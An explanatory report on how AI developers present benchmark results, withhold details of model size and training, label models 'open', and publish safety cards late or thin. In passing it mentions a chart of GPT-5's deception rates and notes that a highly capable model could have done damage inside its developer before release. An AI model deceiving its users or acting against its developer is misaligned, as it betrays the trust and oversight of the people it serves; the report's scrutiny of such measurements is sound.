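Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed tired staff working late and said "human error got in the way". VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that he also said the blog post and system card were accurate. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes the company's phrase, "unintentional chart crime". PC Gamer also thought incompetence was more likely than conspiracy, but it found the original video still online and took this as a sign that OpenAI didn't much care.

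Carelessness explains these mistakes better than an intent to mislead. Anyone who read the labels could see the first mistake, and the second made GPT-5 look more deceptive than its predecessor, when OpenAI was claiming it was less so. Such mistakes may be more likely because, as Forlini reports, separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the metrics and send them to a central team for publication.

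OpenAI's scores in the corrected SWE-bench chart came from only 477 of the 500 tasks, which it says were the ones it had validated on its own infrastructure. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5%, and some observers suspected OpenAI of dropping inconvenient tasks. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. It needed to solve 16 of them to stay ahead, and at its average rate it would have solved about 17. OpenAI called the result a new state of the art, but the 0.4-point lead was far smaller than the standard error of either score.

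### Anthropic's corrected charts

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced a launch chart that had shown Claude Sonnet 5 trailing the more expensive Opus 4.8. The chart plotted scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, against cost. Anthropic explains in a dated note at the end of *Claude Sonnet 5* that it had used a simpler method than its standard one, and that the simpler method underestimated the new model. The new chart uses the method from the system card, with a budget of 10 million tokens per task. Sonnet 5 is roughly level with Opus 4.8 in the corrected results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

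Schmalbach, a software developer, notes in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that the chart's cost axis now extends to $50 instead of about $10. Schmalbach accepts that the new method may be better but wanted Anthropic to keep the old chart beside the new one, with the data for both. Readers could then have seen how much of Sonnet's improvement came from spending more.

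The original mistake hurt Anthropic's own product, so it was hardly a deception. The correction is harder to judge, because a company has more reason to look for errors when its new model does badly than when it does well. Anthropic does sometimes publish embarrassing corrections. According to the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with one of scores on semi-private puzzles. It also admitted that the training data had included puzzles from the public test set, after first saying that it had trained only on puzzles from the training set.

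### "State of the art" and "most aligned"

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with charts that plot scores against cost at several effort settings. In a footnote about the chart for Frontier-Bench, a coding test, Anthropic explains that the scores are averages of five attempts per task, names the harness, and discloses that an older model handled requests that safeguards blocked. The footnote gives no margin of error. Such charts favor Opus 5, which costs half as much as Fable 5, but they also help customers who pay by the task.

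The text makes a looser claim, in which Anthropic calls Opus 5 the new state of the art on coding and office-work evaluations "like Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA". Readers can check the two named tests, but "like" extends the claim to others that they can't identify. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on eight of 13 benchmarks. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, Opus 5 would win at least eight about 29% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which is a better summary of the results.

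Anthropic calls Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date", bases this on an automated audit of the model's behaviour and names the Claude models it compared. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" at the top of its post, but further down calls it only "our most aligned model". A company can support a claim about its own models by testing only those models. To support the broader claim, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with every serious rival, which its table doesn't do.

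Astra ranks behind three Claude models on the Artificial Analysis index, which undercuts OpenAI's "most intelligent" claim. OpenAI also calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but it comes first on only three of the six coding rows. On one of those three, DeepSWE, it leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by just 0.3 points.

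## What do companies leave out about a model's size, training and openness?

To judge how impressive a model's benchmark score is, a reader may need to know the model's size, how much computation its training took and whether its training data included the test questions. OpenAI published most of this information for its leading model in 2020 and almost none of it in 2023. Anthropic and Google now withhold much the same information.

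### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). In its 2020 GPT-3 paper, OpenAI named the sources of the training data, gave the weight of each and said it had trained the model on 300 billion tokens of text. It also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI estimated how much the overlap had affected the scores.

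The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reason. It does disclose that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data before a further stage based on human feedback.

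*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, is more favorable to the GPT-4 report. It credits OpenAI with presenting benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and limitations together, and with influencing the rest of the industry by doing so. That assessment is fair, since OpenAI told readers a good deal about how GPT-4 behaved, but the company disclosed very little about how it made the model.

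*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without the training code and only 4 with open-source code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. The most common release method, used for 45 of the 95 models, was an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the company's servers.

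The research organisation Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as a record score or many citations, so the figure of 80 out of 95 is weak evidence about ordinary models. The total also varies. Stanford HAI's web summary lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, while the chapter lists 50 and 30.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. These omissions distort statistics on the whole field. Published parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks actual counts have probably kept growing. Many of the large published figures now come from China. According to Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, the largest Chinese models before July 2026 had 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then raised the figure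 to 2.8 trillion. Because the American companies have stopped reporting these figures, a chart of published sizes could easily make it look as if Chinese models have overtaken American ones.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most thorough measurement of what companies withhold is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. Foundation models include large language models and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, computation and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, its tests and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company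 handles misuse.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an earlier assessment of GPT-4, includes a "data size" indicator, which a company meets by giving the amount of training data to one significant figure, for example "4 trillion tokens". OpenAI got 0, and the researchers justified the score by quoting the sentence about competition and safety from the GPT-4 report. Some indicators are stricter. "Basic model properties" requires a company to disclose the kinds of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture, so a company that gives everything except the size doesn't get the point.

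The researchers ask each company to report on its own practices, then score the report and discuss the scores with the company. In 2025, 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

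| Company | Flagship model | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open-weight | 64 | **95** |
| Writer | closed | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | open-weight | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | closed | 51 | 46 |
| Google | closed | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | closed | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | closed | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | open-weight | – | 32 |
| Meta | open-weight | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | open-weight | – | 26 |
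| Mistral | closed | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | closed | – | 14 |
| xAI | closed | – | 14 |
| **Mean of all companies scored that year** | | **58** | **41** |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, no points for basic information about their models. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did, and without it the 2025 mean score would be 36. Open-weight developers average 50 and the others 35, but this gap also depends on IBM. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three well-known open-weight developers, are all in the bottom half.

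The mean score fell from 58 to 41, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of earlier progress, but much of that 17-point fall came from a change in which companies were scored. The five developers that appeared only in 2024 had averaged 63 that year, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49.

Even the 6 points are hard to interpret, because in 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time, adding new topics, merging old ones and raising the standard for several others. A company could publish the same facts in both years and still lose points. The reports that companies submitted also raised the 2024 scores, since they contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The cleanest check would be to score the 2025 disclosures with the 2024 indicators too, or to compare only the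 indicators that didn't change.

Some of the decline is certainly due to companies disclosing less. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, while Anthropic lost only 5 under the same new rules. The new indicators alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### Size and claims of efficiency

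A company that calls its model efficient may mean that it is small, cheap to run or cheap to buy. A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for all its parameters, but the computation it needs to produce an answer depends mostly on its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, so the model uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token.

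Customers who don't know a model's size sometimes guess it from the price, but this is unreliable. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total and active parameter counts but costs a third less, at $2 and $10.

Outsiders can compare a model's performance with its size only if the size is known, and developers might not make these comparisons themselves. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from a nonprofit laboratory, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. That would give Grok 4 about 2.9 trillion parameters. The smaller size may still limit OLMo's ability. A chart in Stanford HAI's web summary puts OLMo 3 at 78.1% on the AIME mathematics test, at least 13 points below every other model shown.

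### Compute and claims of progress

A new model may outperform its predecessor because the developer found a better method, or because it used the same method with far more computation. The difference matters for predicting how much the next model will improve, since a company can't multiply its spending by ten every year.

Outsiders can estimate training compute if they know the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly what OpenAI reported. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation uses only the active parameters. Each trillion tokens of training text for Kimi K3 would take about 6.2 × 10²³ operations, about twice as many as all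 of GPT-3's training.

If a company withholds both numbers, this method fails. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI can instead estimate the compute from the type of hardware and how long the company used it. When that information is missing too, Epoch sometimes infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores, by comparing them with those of models whose compute is known. Such an estimate may be good enough for a chart of long-term growth, but it can't show whether a company used its compute well, because a model with an unusually good training method would look as if it had used more compute.

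Post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and skills, makes this even harder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". The company reports gains in every field it trained for and credits them partly to improvements in its software. Without knowing how much larger the compute was, a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the software.

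### Training data and test questions

Memorised answers can raise a model's test score by several points. Suppose a test has 200 questions, 40 of which were in the model's training data. The model gets 95% of those 40 right and 60% of the other 160, so it answers 38 + 96 = 134 correctly and scores 67%. An equally capable model that was not trained on any of the questions would score 60%, 7 points lower.

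A developer could disclose how much its training data overlaps with test questions without publishing the data. It could search the data for the questions, then report how many it found and how the model did on the rest. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-3. But Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies, not even IBM, adequately discloses this overlap.

When companies don't disclose what a model was trained on, testers can use private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it depends on private test sets or on answers that aren't public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had ranked fourth on the old index, fell to ninth. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, connects the redesign to efforts to counter training on old test questions. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks Chinese laboratories have simply given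 mathematics and science a low priority.

The detailed scores favour Hsu's explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worst, relative to the leaders, on a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The questions in the original exam have been public since early 2025, so a model trained to memorise tests should have done well there. Kimi was also far behind on a new set of scientific tasks, with 34% against 63%. It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which isn't mainly about science. Moonshot hasn't published its overlap figures, so readers have to guess from the pattern of scores.

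### Do the reasons for secrecy fit what is withheld?

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about the model's size and training. A company could also cite security, meaning protecting the model from theft.

Competition is the most convincing reason for withholding training methods and the exact mixture of data. Companies spend heavily to find out which data helps, and a rival could copy a published recipe for free. A parameter count is much less useful to a rival, especially if it is rounded to one significant figure. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' sizes and remain competitive, but anyone who downloads those models can count the parameters anyway, so their example doesn't prove that OpenAI would lose nothing by publishing its own. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business,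 but IBM sells mainly to other companies and doesn't compete for the top of the rankings.

The safety argument for secrecy is also strongest for methods. A detailed account of how to train a model to find software flaws could help someone build a dangerous one. It is hard to see how an attacker could misuse the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the share of test questions in the training data. Sometimes safety is a reason to disclose facts about the data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the model for download. Outsiders who want to test whether this worked need to know roughly what the company removed.

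A company could have security reasons for not disclosing which data centres hold a model and how it guards them, but those reasons don't explain why it would hide the model's size or where its training text came from.

Companies may also keep their data sources secret to avoid lawsuits, though they don't advertise this reason. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over its use of books. A company that lists its sources may give the next plaintiff evidence for a claim. This is a strong incentive for secrecy, but it shouldn't persuade the public that the secrecy is justified.

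Companies' reasons for withholding technical details are all weaker when the information goes to a few people in confidence. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. An auditor could confirm how much compute was used, or check the training data for test questions, without making the training details public. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies to give regulators some information that they don't have to make public.

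### What "open" means

Many companies call their models open, and they can mean anything from a free download to full access to the code and data. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. A system is open-source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer has to release three things:

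- the parameters
- the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

Under this compromise, the developer doesn't have to release all the training data. Supporters argued that privacy and copyright law often forbid sharing it, and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly every useful model, including medical ones. Critics answered that nobody can fully study a model without its data. Whether the data is needed depends on what the user wants to do. The parameters and code are enough to adapt a model to a new task, but a researcher checking whether test questions were in the training data needs the data or a reliable way to search it.

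The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts models into three classes instead of labelling them simply open or not. A Class III "open model" release includes the architecture, final parameters and basic documentation under open licences. Class II, "open tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "open science", adds the training data and a full research paper. These classes are more useful than a single label for comparing releases, because they recognise partial openness and show what is missing. Class I is also stricter than the Open Source Initiative's standard because it requires the training data.

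Few models that companies call open meet either standard in full. The Open Source Initiative checked several models while writing its definition. OLMo and Pythia, both from nonprofit research groups, passed, but Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral didn't. Meta had promoted Llama as open source, although its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

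In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse rated more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licences. They found that many models described as open source were open-weight at best, and their developers often withheld information about the training data. They call this "open-washing". More recently, Baack and colleagues classified only 10 of 139 releases from 2025 as fully open-source, and Türkoğlu found that just 2 of 40 reports on open-weight models described the data mixture well enough to rebuild it.

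Licences can become stricter from one version to the next, as Moonshot AI's did (Willison, 2026). In July 2025, the company released Kimi K2 under a "modified MIT" licence, which took one of the most permissive software licences and added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence drops that description and requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Most people who download Kimi K3 will never notice the restriction, but it makes the model open-weight rather than open-source, because not everyone can use it for any purpose without asking.

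### Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model without weights

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 as its "most capable 3T-class open-weight model to date". Customers could use the model that day through Moonshot's own services, but nobody could download its weights. The company promised to release them by 4 November.

Reporters and testers labelled Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. Constantin, writing for TNW on launch day, called it an open-weight model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted the same day that it was "not yet open weights". The testing firm Artificial Analysis labelled it a "Proprietary model" on its launch page, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and ranked it fourth of 215 with 55 points. Four days later, when the firm presented its new index, it called Kimi K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model but noted that the weights were not yet released.

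The label changes how far open-weight models appear to be behind the best closed ones. The table shows the gap to the leading model in index points. The figure at the top right comes from a report in The Decoder that Pearl quotes.

| Version of the index | Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight | Counting only weights already released |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.3 | 3 | 12 |
| Version 5 | 12 | **26** |

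Artificial Analysis announced that the gap had widened "from 3 points to 12", a consistent comparison because both figures count Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a company that wanted to run the best open-weight model available that day on its own computers was 26 points behind. Someone who compared the 12 in the upper right with the 12 in the lower left would conclude that nothing had changed.

Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro as promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the model was available for download, about two weeks after its launch. Moonshot had also launched Kimi K3 in July before releasing its weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that developers couldn't yet inspect, modify or run that model themselves. Moonshot had promised to release the weights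 eleven days later.

A delay of this length does little harm if the company delivers, and there is no sign that Moonshot inflated its scores. It claimed 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 67%. But the attention comes in the first days, so a company can get credit for openness before it has released the weights. Until then, outsiders also can't check that the downloadable model will be the one that earned the scores, which was the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. "Weights promised by 4 November" would have been an accurate label from the first day, and a tester could rerun a few benchmarks once the weights were available.

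### Services that use more than one model

A customer who sends a request to a named model may get an answer from another one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the company publicly described it as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. The following month, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional messages with a model they hadn't selected. OpenAI then confirmed that it was testing a new safety router, and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

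Testers disagree about how to score a fallback model's answers, as they did with Fable 5. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the tasks it handles itself, and the service passes 8% of all tasks to an older model that solves 60% of them. The service scores 78.4% if the tester counts the older model's answers and 73.6% if the tester treats those tasks as failures. That difference of almost 5 points would change which model comes first in many comparison tables.

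A router can also raise a score. Models A and B from the invented example at the start solve 124 and 120 of the 200 programming tasks. If both can solve 90 of the tasks, at least one of them can solve 154. A service that chose between them at random would average 61%. A service that always picked the right model would score 77%, although neither model scores more than 62% alone. Its operator could rank well above both models without having trained either.

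The case for ranking services that combine several models beside single models is that customers pay for the answers and have no reason to care how many models produced them. The line is also hard to draw, since a single model with tools, retries and a good harness is already more than a set of parameters. The case against is that researchers use the rankings to see what a particular model can do and which laboratory is making progress, and they can't learn either from a combined score. The operator can also replace one of the models overnight, and the old score would stay in the table under the same name.

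Rankings of products and rankings of models are both useful as long as nobody mixes them. A service that routes requests among several models belongs in a list of products, with its price and speed, and also in a list of models if the tester can switch the routing off. For that, the company would have to disclose which models the service uses and what share of the test requests went to each.

Even a service that offers only one model may not run the version its developer tested. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with less precision to save memory and computation, and this can make its answers slightly worse. Wan and colleagues therefore added an indicator for whether a company discloses the quantization of the model it serves to customers. Customers who suspect a difference can run the original model and compare the answers if its weights are open, but otherwise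 only the company can make that comparison.

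## Are safety results published on time and in usable detail?

Release announcements rarely include safety benchmarks, so readers who want to know whether a model is dangerous depend on its model card or system card. A company may publish no card, publish one weeks after people have started using the model, or include too little detail for readers to judge the model's safety. Lateness and lack of detail are separate problems, so a card published on launch day can still be useless.

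### Missing and late cards in 2025

*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes earlier promises by AI companies to publish this information. At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading companies committed to publishing reports on all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group that included xAI promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risk assessments.

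Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in March 2025 and said it beat competitors by "meaningful margins". The announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to the newsletter Transformer. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release and a week after *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the missing card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had finished them and was holding back the results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was correct. Google published a longer report in late June.

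OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the company's limit for release, and Kahn and Nolan point out that the public couldn't know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

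xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". xAI did explain one fault after the release: when asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company eventually published its first model card and a risk framework. Grok 4's card was therefore late, while GPT-4.1's never came.

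### The releases of 2026

By 2026, the delays were much shorter.

| Model | First public access | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025, longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | later in 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | same day |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none of its own |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
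| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | same day, corrected on 17 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | same day |

OpenAI published its card for Astra on the day it opened the model to a limited set of organisations, so most customers could have read it before they got access. Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). Google's cards for its four Flash models of 2026 are dated from 19 May to 2 September. That is 106 days, the same period in which Fortune counted the four launches, so at least the first and last cards probably came out on launch day.

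xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, was the slowest of the four. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Park criticised the company for shipping it with no card. The criticism was correct at the time, but SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 followed on 14 July. For Grok 4.6, the company managed both on one day. Speed may have had a cost, because five days later it corrected several results, including those on a hacking test and on self-harm. The changelog in SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 names the corrected tests but not the old scores, so a reader can't see there how large the errors were.

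### What counts as a release?

Most of the arguments about missing cards are about whether the model needed one.

Google promises in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability. Waiting has some merit, since a preview may change within weeks. But the chance of misuse depends on who can use a model, whatever the company calls it, and people could already use this one through Google's developer tools. Google was also offering it widely to American college students.

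In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro. The online essay *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) argues that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks. According to the essay, OpenAI has been releasing Pro models without their own system cards since at least o3-pro.

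OpenAI doesn't consider a Pro version a separate model. Its GPT-5 system card describes the Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model with a setting that uses more computation in parallel. A second card would add little if the tests of the ordinary model already allowed that much computation, but otherwise the omission could matter a great deal. In the invented example at the start, four attempts raised a one-in-three chance of success to about 80%, and a system that can recognise the successful attempt gets most of that benefit. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it tests the Pro version separately when the extra computation could materially change the risk. This rule is reasonable as long as the card also states which tests it applied to.

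Companies also have to decide whether an update needs a new card. Bankston worried that publishing cards "once per model family" would leave out fine-tuned versions, which are existing models with some further training and can behave quite differently from the original. Grok 4.6 is such a version, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Grok 4.6 scored 65.9% at high effort on the programming test DeepSWE, up from 54.0% for Grok 4.5. An update that adds 12 points in programming could plausibly add as much in hacking, so SpaceXAI was right to publish a new card.

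Companies also publish cards too late to cover their own use of a model before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, the company strengthened its internal security and now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use a model like Astra. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it could have done damage inside OpenAI before any customer saw it. The British lawmakers' definition of deployment would not cover this period of internal use. Developers produce new internal versions too often to publish a card for each one, but a short report when staff first get broad access to a much more capable model would be easier to justify.

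### Cards with too little detail

A reader needs some way to decide whether a card contains enough. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

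| Group | Criteria | What the company should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | which danger the test concerns and what score would be worrying |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | which version it tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | average or maximum scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions |
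| Baseline performance | 5 | how human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | what it concluded, what would have changed its mind and how long its staff had to consider the results |

Each criterion has a "minimum", worth half a point, and further requirements for "full credit", worth a whole point. For the number of questions, the minimum is to state it. If the company used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the original test's length and how the company chose the subset. For uncertainty, a labelled confidence interval earns half a point, and adding the number of runs earns the full point. A card that meets the extra requirements but not the whole minimum gets nothing.

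STREAM measures only how well a test is reported. A company could get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly, but readers could then see that the test was poor. The information must also be in the card itself, so a company that leaves out human scores loses those points even if the scores appear in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because these were among the most detailed available. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so the comparison counts 23 criteria.

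Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports for at least one test, and eight were met in full. No single report met nearly as many. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The three companies disclosed few of the same details. All of them used some version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts. None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. In particular, Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of how testers tried to get the model's best performance, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion about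 its abilities.

Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using an easier format with one correct choice per question. The equal scores suggest no progress, but when the test's makers ran both models on their recommended format, which requires selecting every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had mentioned the format but not how it might affect the result.

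Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took the harder format of that test.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they admit others could grade some items differently. To try to limit this, they discussed every judgement as a group and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The companies couldn't have followed STREAM, because it came out after their reports. Reed and colleagues also have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

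The Grok 4.5 card shows that thin reporting continued into 2026. SpaceXAI calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold" but doesn't say what the threshold is. The coding chapter compares Grok with up to five other models per test, but the biology and chemistry chapter gives only Grok's scores, with no margins of error and no scores from human experts or other models. Grok scored 65.5% on the virology test, but the card doesn't specify the answer format. That score would be slightly better than o3's in the easier format and far better in the harder one.

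xAI also changed the purpose of its system card. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, set out to assess the model's safety. Three months later, xAI described the Grok 4.5 card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. The chapters on hacking and biology in that card start on page 14.

### When each model is compared with the last

McCaslin and colleagues accept comparisons with other models when human scores are unavailable, but they warn of a "ratcheting" effect. If a company judges each model by how close it is to the last one, the absolute level of danger can rise a long way without any single release looking alarming.

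Suppose a company considers a model safe to release if it scores no more than 5 points above its predecessor on a test of dangerous knowledge. Before the first release, independent experts had said that a score of 50% would be worrying.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% | 46% | **50%** | **54%** |
| Rise since the previous release | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
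| Rise since the first release | – | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

Every release passes the company's rule, but the sixth reaches the experts' limit and the seventh exceeds it. Testing only the difference between successive models for statistical significance can make this worse. If the test has 100 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the company could truthfully report "no significant increase" six times in a row, although the total rise of 24 points is about three and a half standard errors.

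In April 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan. If every company had such a rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI also used a comparison to explain why it didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1. It said the model was not "frontier", a label that any model loses once its developer has a better one.

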